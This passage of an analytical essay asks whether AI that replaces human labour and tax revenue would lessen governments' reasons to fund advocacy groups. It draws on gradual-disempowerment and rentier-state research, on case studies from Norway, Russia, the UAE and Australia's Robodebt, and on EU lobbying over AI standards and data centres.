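The politicians who kept funding advocates for poor and disabled people needed votes, and their governments needed taxes, workers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work and brought in most of the revenue, a government would need its people less and might see less reason to fund advocacy on their behalf.

### What a government needs from its people

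*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general hypothesis that people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces the human contributions those institutions needed. For this to happen, ministries and companies only have to keep choosing machines that work faster and cost less than people; no AI system has to rebel.

In their view, elections are the visible reason states heed their citizens, but the state's practical dependence on people may matter more. A government needs people to earn taxable income, so it has reason to educate them. It needs soldiers and police who will obey, so it can't treat their families too badly. It also needs officials and judges, who apply the law with some discretion and sometimes refuse an order.

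AI could reduce governments' need for their citizens' taxes and labor. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, surveillance and autonomous weapons could do much of the work of police and soldiers, and AI systems could draft, interpret and apply laws. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reached a similar conclusion in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare a future AI economy to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers have little financial reason to invest in ordinary people. Their remedy includes AI tools that make workers more valuable instead of replacing them, because people who remain economically useful keep their bargaining power.

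Neither work discusses government grants to advocacy groups, so applying the argument to those grants requires a further inference. A government that benefits little from a healthy and cooperative population is not much harmed when a patients' organization closes, and it has less reason to find out what patients want.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) develops the argument about taxes with a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labor. As a share of the economy, this maximum is (1−*α*)/[1+*ε*(1−*α*)], where *α* is capital's share of national income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. Labor receives about 60 percent of American income, so *α* is about 0.4. With *ε* set at 0.5 for illustration, the maximum is 46 percent of the economy. If labor's share fell to 10 percent, the maximum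 would fall to 9.5 percent, and the government would have to find most of its money elsewhere.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes.) At 10 percent, a customer's $100 bill would bring in $10. They want to tax only final consumers, so the government would still depend on people who had money to spend. But if most of those people lived on state benefits, the government would be taxing back its own payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution of this kind gives the state economic power over its citizens.

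Irwin and colleagues also claim that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political power. The comparison with oil states is therefore more useful for predicting how much political power citizens would have than for predicting whether they would be poor.

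### The evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes on its population. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether such income harms democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's democracy score with its reliance on oil exports five years earlier, adjusting for income, religion and the country's earlier level of democracy. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere.

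Ross suggested several reasons. Oil governments can tax lightly, so people demand less from them, and they can afford patronage and large security forces. He also described a "group formation" effect, in which a government uses its oil money to keep independent social groups from forming. This part of his theory is the closest to funded advocacy, but he had no data on groups and used the size of government relative to the economy instead. That is a poor substitute, since Sweden has a large government and many independent associations.

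Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected to comparing one country with another. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain why it isn't a democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared changes in democracy in resource-rich countries with those in similar countries without the resources. They found no general harm to democracy, and in some tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

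Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period Haber and Menaldo studied hid a change in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry, and when Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data, oil appeared to hinder democracy from about 1980 on. If they are right, income frees a government from depending on its citizens only when the government itself receives it. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, as oil profits once did. A government that depended on a few such companies might listen to them more than to its citizens, but it would not be as free as a state that owns its oil.

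In *The Political Resource Curse* (2014), David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that income from resources such as oil made dictatorships less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. This is the most reassuring result for the United States and the European Union, where most of the funded groups work.

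The record of oil states is only partly reassuring. Few established democracies have lived mainly on oil, so there are not many cases to learn from. Oil has also never replaced soldiers, tax inspectors or judges. Kuwait's rulers still needed people to staff the government even when they did not need to tax them. If AI did replace those people, the danger would be greater than the record of oil states suggests.

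### What oil-rich governments do with organized groups

Norway funds organizations that campaign against its main export. Nature and Youth, an environmental group for young people, receives state operating grants. In 2016 it and Greenpeace, which takes no government money, sued the Norwegian state over licenses to look for oil in the Barents Sea. They lost in the Supreme Court in 2020, but in January 2024 an Oslo court ruled in their favor in a second case, about three other oil and gas fields. The state continued to fund Nature and Youth after the first lawsuit.

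Drago and Laine treat Norway as an exception and attribute this to its strong democratic institutions. Norway had a parliamentary government long before oil companies found the Ekofisk field in 1969. But it also avoided becoming a full rentier state. It puts its oil money in a fund and spends only a small percentage of the fund each year, enough to cover about a quarter of the government's budget. Norwegians still pay high taxes on income and purchases. Norway shows that a democracy can receive a great deal of oil money and keep funding its critics, but not what would happen if the government stopped needing taxpayers.

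Russia also funds organized groups, but on very different terms. The president's office has given grants to nonprofits since the 2000s, and in 2017 it created the Presidential Grants Fund to run the competition for them. *Two for One* (2020), by Christian Fröhlich and Yulia Skokova, argues that the government used these grants both to hand over social services to nonprofits and to strengthen its own legitimacy. Many recipients help disabled people or run sports clubs. Others, like the nationalist motorcycle club the Night Wolves, promote official ideas of patriotism.

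Russian officials at first funded some critics. For Human Rights, a movement that defended prisoners and protesters, won presidential grants in the 2010s, but Russia's Supreme Court ordered it to close in 2019. A 2012 law had already made foreign money dangerous to accept, by requiring groups that took it and engaged in "political activity" to register as foreign agents. Since December 2022, the law has also barred foreign agents from state financial support. A Russian group that wants a public grant therefore has to avoid the foreign agent label, and officials decide which groups get that label.

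Russia isn't a pure rentier state either. Oil and gas brought in about half of federal revenue in the early 2010s but only about 30 percent in 2024, and the government raised its sales tax in 2026. It also needs hundreds of thousands of men to fight in Ukraine. Yet it still controls organized groups, so a state's dependence on its people for money and soldiers does not guarantee them an independent voice.

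The United Arab Emirates comes closer to the pure case, with no personal income tax and a population made up mostly of foreign workers. In 2011 the Emirati associations of lawyers and teachers signed a petition for an elected parliament. The government dismissed their boards and appointed new ones. Officials could still consult the associations, but members no longer chose who spoke for them. The Emirates had never been a democracy, so oil did not take this freedom away, but the episode illustrates what Ross meant by a government that prevents independent groups from forming without abolishing organizations.

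These cases suggest that a state that needs its people less might keep paying for organizations. Russia and the Emirates keep the organizations but control who leads them or who can get money. Counting grants or associations would not show this change in control.

### People who were never much use to the treasury

The American government paid for organizations to represent poor people and retired people, though both groups pay little income tax and supply little labor. This is a serious objection to the whole argument, because if governments listened only to economically useful people, the community action agencies and the aging network would never have existed.

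The objection needs one qualification, because officials did see some poor people as soldiers and workers the country was losing. In January 1964 a presidential task force reported in *One-Third of a Nation* that about a third of young American men would fail the tests for military service. Moynihan had helped start that inquiry, and the administration used its findings to argue for job training in the War on Poverty. But the need for soldiers and workers explains a training program better than it explains seats on a board, and it doesn't explain nursing home ombudsmen at all.

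Votes, fear of disorder and agencies' interests explain more of this funding. Retired people vote at high rates. The compromise that gave minority groups more seats on the Los Angeles antipoverty agency came within days of the Watts riot. The officials who ran programs for older people wanted allies in Congress. All of these reasons remain when AI takes over people's jobs.

Campbell found that older Americans became more active in politics as Social Security grew, which is also evidence against a simple version of the rentier argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who live on redistributed AI wealth to lose influence over the state that pays them. Campbell's finding suggests that they might instead become its most attentive voters, at least if the law entitles them to the money and politicians need their votes.

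A supporter of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis could reply that governments gave whole populations political rights, including the vote, because they needed mass armies and educated workers. People who contribute little now benefit from rights that others won. On this account, retirees have influence because they belong to an electorate that the state needs as a whole. A government that no longer needed most of that electorate might weaken everyone's rights.

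This reply is plausible over several generations, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since any influence that poor or retired people have now can be explained as left over from the past. It also changes the forecast, because grants for advocacy would be fairly safe until elections could no longer remove a government, even if most people had stopped working. Losing the grants would then be a small problem compared with losing the power to vote a government out.

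### What AI does to each reason for paying

AI affects each of the six motives for funding advocacy differently. It has little effect on an agency's wish for a constituency, because the officials who run meal programs will want organized older voters on their side as long as Congress sets their budget.

AI may make some kinds of support, such as letters and public comments, less valuable. In 2017 the American communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. Language models can now make every letter different. A legislator who no longer trusts letters has more use for an organization that can bring real constituents to his office, as Meals on Wheels America does with its local leaders.

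AI most directly threatens governments' motive to pay advocates for information. In the earlier example of a ministry deciding on a pesticide limit, two partisan advocates were cheaper than one neutral investigator. Suppose AI cuts the cost of searching for evidence by 90 percent but leaves the chance of finding any at 40 percent.

| Cost of searching one side | Expected bill for two advocates | Expected bill for a neutral investigator | Saved by using advocates |
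| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $6,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| $600 | $1,200 | $3,600 | $2,400 |

Advocates still cost a third as much, but the ministry may no longer think the saving is worth the trouble. It needed bonuses because it could not see how hard a person had searched for evidence. It can record an AI system's searches and have the system look for evidence on each side, so it may not need bonuses at all.

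Governments already use AI to read what the public sends them. In May 2025 the British government reported its first use of Consult, a tool that sorts answers to public consultations into themes. The consultation, in which the Scottish government asked how it should regulate cosmetic treatments such as lip fillers, received more than 2,000 responses. The British government said the tool's results were nearly identical to those of officials who did the same work, and hoped such tools would save 75,000 days of analysis a year.

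The government that built the tool made that comparison, and agreement on the main themes is an easy test. If a tool misfiles 5 percent of 2,000 responses, the 100 mistakes would hardly change the ranking of an opinion that 800 people share, but they could hide a danger that only 15 people have noticed. A count of themes can also treat a federation that speaks for 200,000 patients as one response among 2,000. Officials can correct for this by reading the federation's submission themselves, but the tool is meant to save them that work.

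Researchers have also asked whether AI can stand in for the public. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer survey questions as if it were thousands of Americans. Its average answers were close to those of real people, but its answers varied less. The researchers then tested how characteristics such as age and party related to the answers. Nearly half of these relationships differed significantly from those among real respondents, and about a third of those that differed ran in the opposite direction.

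Such errors could affect the people who most need representation. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by language models with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over. A ministry that relied on those models would have misjudged the people the aging network represents.

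The best results came from interviewing people first. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to predict their answers to a standard survey. The model predicted those answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But somebody still has to find and interview the people being simulated, and a shelter or an association can reach homeless people or elderly immigrants more easily than a ministry can.

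Even a perfect simulation would replace only part of what a group does. A health minister could use it to learn that patients would dislike a new charge, but it could not take the minister to court, talk to reporters or persuade patients to vote against him.

AI also makes monitoring cheaper. A legislature that could inspect only 50 of its 1,000 benefit offices a year might use software to read the files of all 1,000, and would then rely less on complaints. But files contain only what officials recorded, so the software would not detect that a clerk had wrongly told a woman not to apply.

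Automation also creates mistakes that an agency may not want to find. From 2015 an Australian program known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' benefits with their average annual income and automatically demanded repayment from people who often owed nothing. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. Victoria Legal Aid, which gets most of its money from government, brought test cases, and in November 2019 the government conceded in one of them that the debt had no legal basis. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not modern AI, but the case for paying outside monitors would be the same. A legislature has more reason to pay them when a single error can affect every file at once.

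Governments that use AI to make decisions will probably still need legitimacy, so they will want to say that they listened to the people affected. This could lead them to favor groups they control. They can satisfy critics who look only at the procedure by consulting friendly groups or publishing an AI summary of public comments.

Officials can narrow a consultation without AI. The European Commission is revising its rules on consulting the public after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found maladministration. In *By invitation only*, a Transparency International EU paper, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object that the revision would let a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation and would set no requirements for balance or transparency when the Commission consults only selected parties. The group wants more access, but anyone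 can check its complaint against the text of the rules.

Co-optation could become more common before it declines. A government has reason to pay people who can cause trouble, and workers who lose their jobs to AI may cause a lot of it. Drago and Laine mention Oman, whose sultan spent oil money on development while fighting an armed rebellion. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help states predict unrest and stop it early. A government with that ability would not have to buy off a protest movement. Until governments have it, conditional grants may look like a cheap way to prevent unrest.

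The parties that want to correct unequal organization are mainly those whose supporters are badly organized. AI could increase the number of such supporters by putting people out of work, because workers who lose their jobs often lose their unions too. If these parties could still win elections, they would have more reason to fund groups for those supporters.

Even if AI makes advocacy cheap, it may not make these grants unnecessary. The sugar example suggests that it would help the wrong people first. In that example, a person paid for a campaign only if her own stake exceeded its cost. If AI cut the cost from $20 million to $100,000, the average sugar farm, which gains at least that much a year from the program, would have reason to pay for a campaign by itself. A shopper with $10 at stake would have no reason to pay until the cost fell below $10.

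Kulveit and colleagues suggest "AI delegates" that could advocate for people's interests and keep up with faster institutions. A delegate that cost its user almost nothing would avoid the shopper's problem. But somebody has to supply it, and one from the government or an AI company would raise the same doubt about independence as a grant. Kulveit and colleagues present delegates as an idea for research and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

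### Who speaks about AI in Brussels

The EU already pays for people to be represented in one part of AI policy, the writing of technical standards. Its AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so the people who write the standards decide much of what the law means in practice.

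A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes most of the standards. Companies send employees to it at their own expense. Under a 2012 regulation, the Commission funds four organizations to represent groups that might otherwise be absent: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms. ANEC must have a mandate from consumer organizations in at least two-thirds of the member states, so it has some claim to represent more than its own staff. The four organizations can comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote.

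Funding lets these groups take part, but not on equal terms with companies. *Bias Baked In* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members of the AI committee and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. Some business presence is inevitable, since engineers at AI companies know how the systems work. But writing a standard takes years, and a consumer group with one specialist can't attend every working group.

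The imbalance appears to be larger in policy on data centers, which house the computers that run AI. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a bill proposed in June 2026, calls cloud and AI technologies "indispensable pillars" of the economy and society. The bill is part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data-center capacity within five to seven years. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, says in *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that the bill would create zones in every member state where builders could bypass some environmental assessments and consultations with residents. The Commission says it will keep environmental safeguards.

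In November 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory published *Highway to Hell*, an investigation of lobbying on this policy. Its researchers searched the Commission's published meeting records for terms such as "data centre", "technological sovereignty" and "AI computing capacity", according to bianet's *Fosil yakıt ve teknoloji devlerinin veri merkezi ittifakı*. Companies and their lobby groups accounted for nearly 94 percent of the meetings they found between December 2024 and October 2026, as Moravanský's *Fosilní a technologické firmy lobbují za datacentra na plyn, ukazuje analýza* (2026) also reports. Oil, gas and power companies and their allies had at least 54 of these meetings.

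The figure is a fair indication of who met senior officials, but it could include meetings about other subjects because "technological sovereignty" is a broad term. A count of individual meetings can also leave out workshops. In reply to an earlier report, the Commission told the group that civil-society organizations had attended its workshops on the bill.

Business also dominates lobbying on other subjects. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel lobbying undermines EU climate policy reforms* reports that nearly two-thirds of more than 30,000 meetings with members of the European Parliament were with commercial interests. The two counts cover different institutions, so the higher figure for data-center policy, 94 percent, is only a rough sign that data-center policy is unusual.

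Britain shows a similar pattern. Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 government bodies about the zones Britain is creating for AI data centers. Between July 2024 and June 2026, ministers and the most senior officials met 137 businesses, two community groups and no environmental organizations, according to UA.News' *UK government held 137 business meetings on data centres*. Lower-ranking officials may have met others.

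More meetings would not necessarily have given the missing groups more influence. Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel* reports a *Financial Times* count of meetings with senior Commission officials and members of Parliament since the June 2024 election. WWF had the most, with 431, followed by Transport & Environment with 410. Both are environmental groups that have received LIFE grants. Google had 302. Despite their many meetings, the environmental groups largely failed to stop the EU from weakening parts of its green program. They mostly met Green and left-wing members, who are in the minority, while the American companies met members of all parties.

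SOMO reports that the vast majority of the public authorities, NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's preparatory consultation did not support the fast-track zones, but the Commission proposed them anyway. It may have had good reasons, since people who oppose a plan are more likely to write in. Still, the case is a reason not to treat a funded reply to a consultation as proof of influence.

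Companies have also tried to limit what the public can find out. Investigate Europe's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* reports that the Commission added to its 2024 rules, almost word for word, an industry-proposed clause that keeps information about the environmental performance of individual data centers confidential. A Commission spokeswoman rejected the accusation of copying, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The clause makes a funded environmental group less useful as a monitor, because the group lacks the data to detect and report breaches.

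This evidence fits one step in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, that companies use the economic importance of AI to gain political influence. It does not prove that dependence on AI is making governments ignore their citizens. The Commission does not depend on AI revenue, and it courted carmakers and farmers in much the same way.

Data centers also give some citizens leverage that oil fields in a desert do not. They need land, water and electricity, often close to towns, so local residents can delay them. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than 100 groups that wanted a halt to new projects planned protests in 15 European countries. A government in a hurry to build has reason to negotiate with such groups, and perhaps to fund some of them.

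A state could also change the law so that fewer people can object. Google has asked the Commission to let only immediate neighbors challenge a data center, and only while officials are deciding how the land may be used, according to The Ditch's *Report warns data centres being pushed by oil industry* (2026). Under such a rule, a national environmental group could keep its grant and staff but have no right to object to the project.
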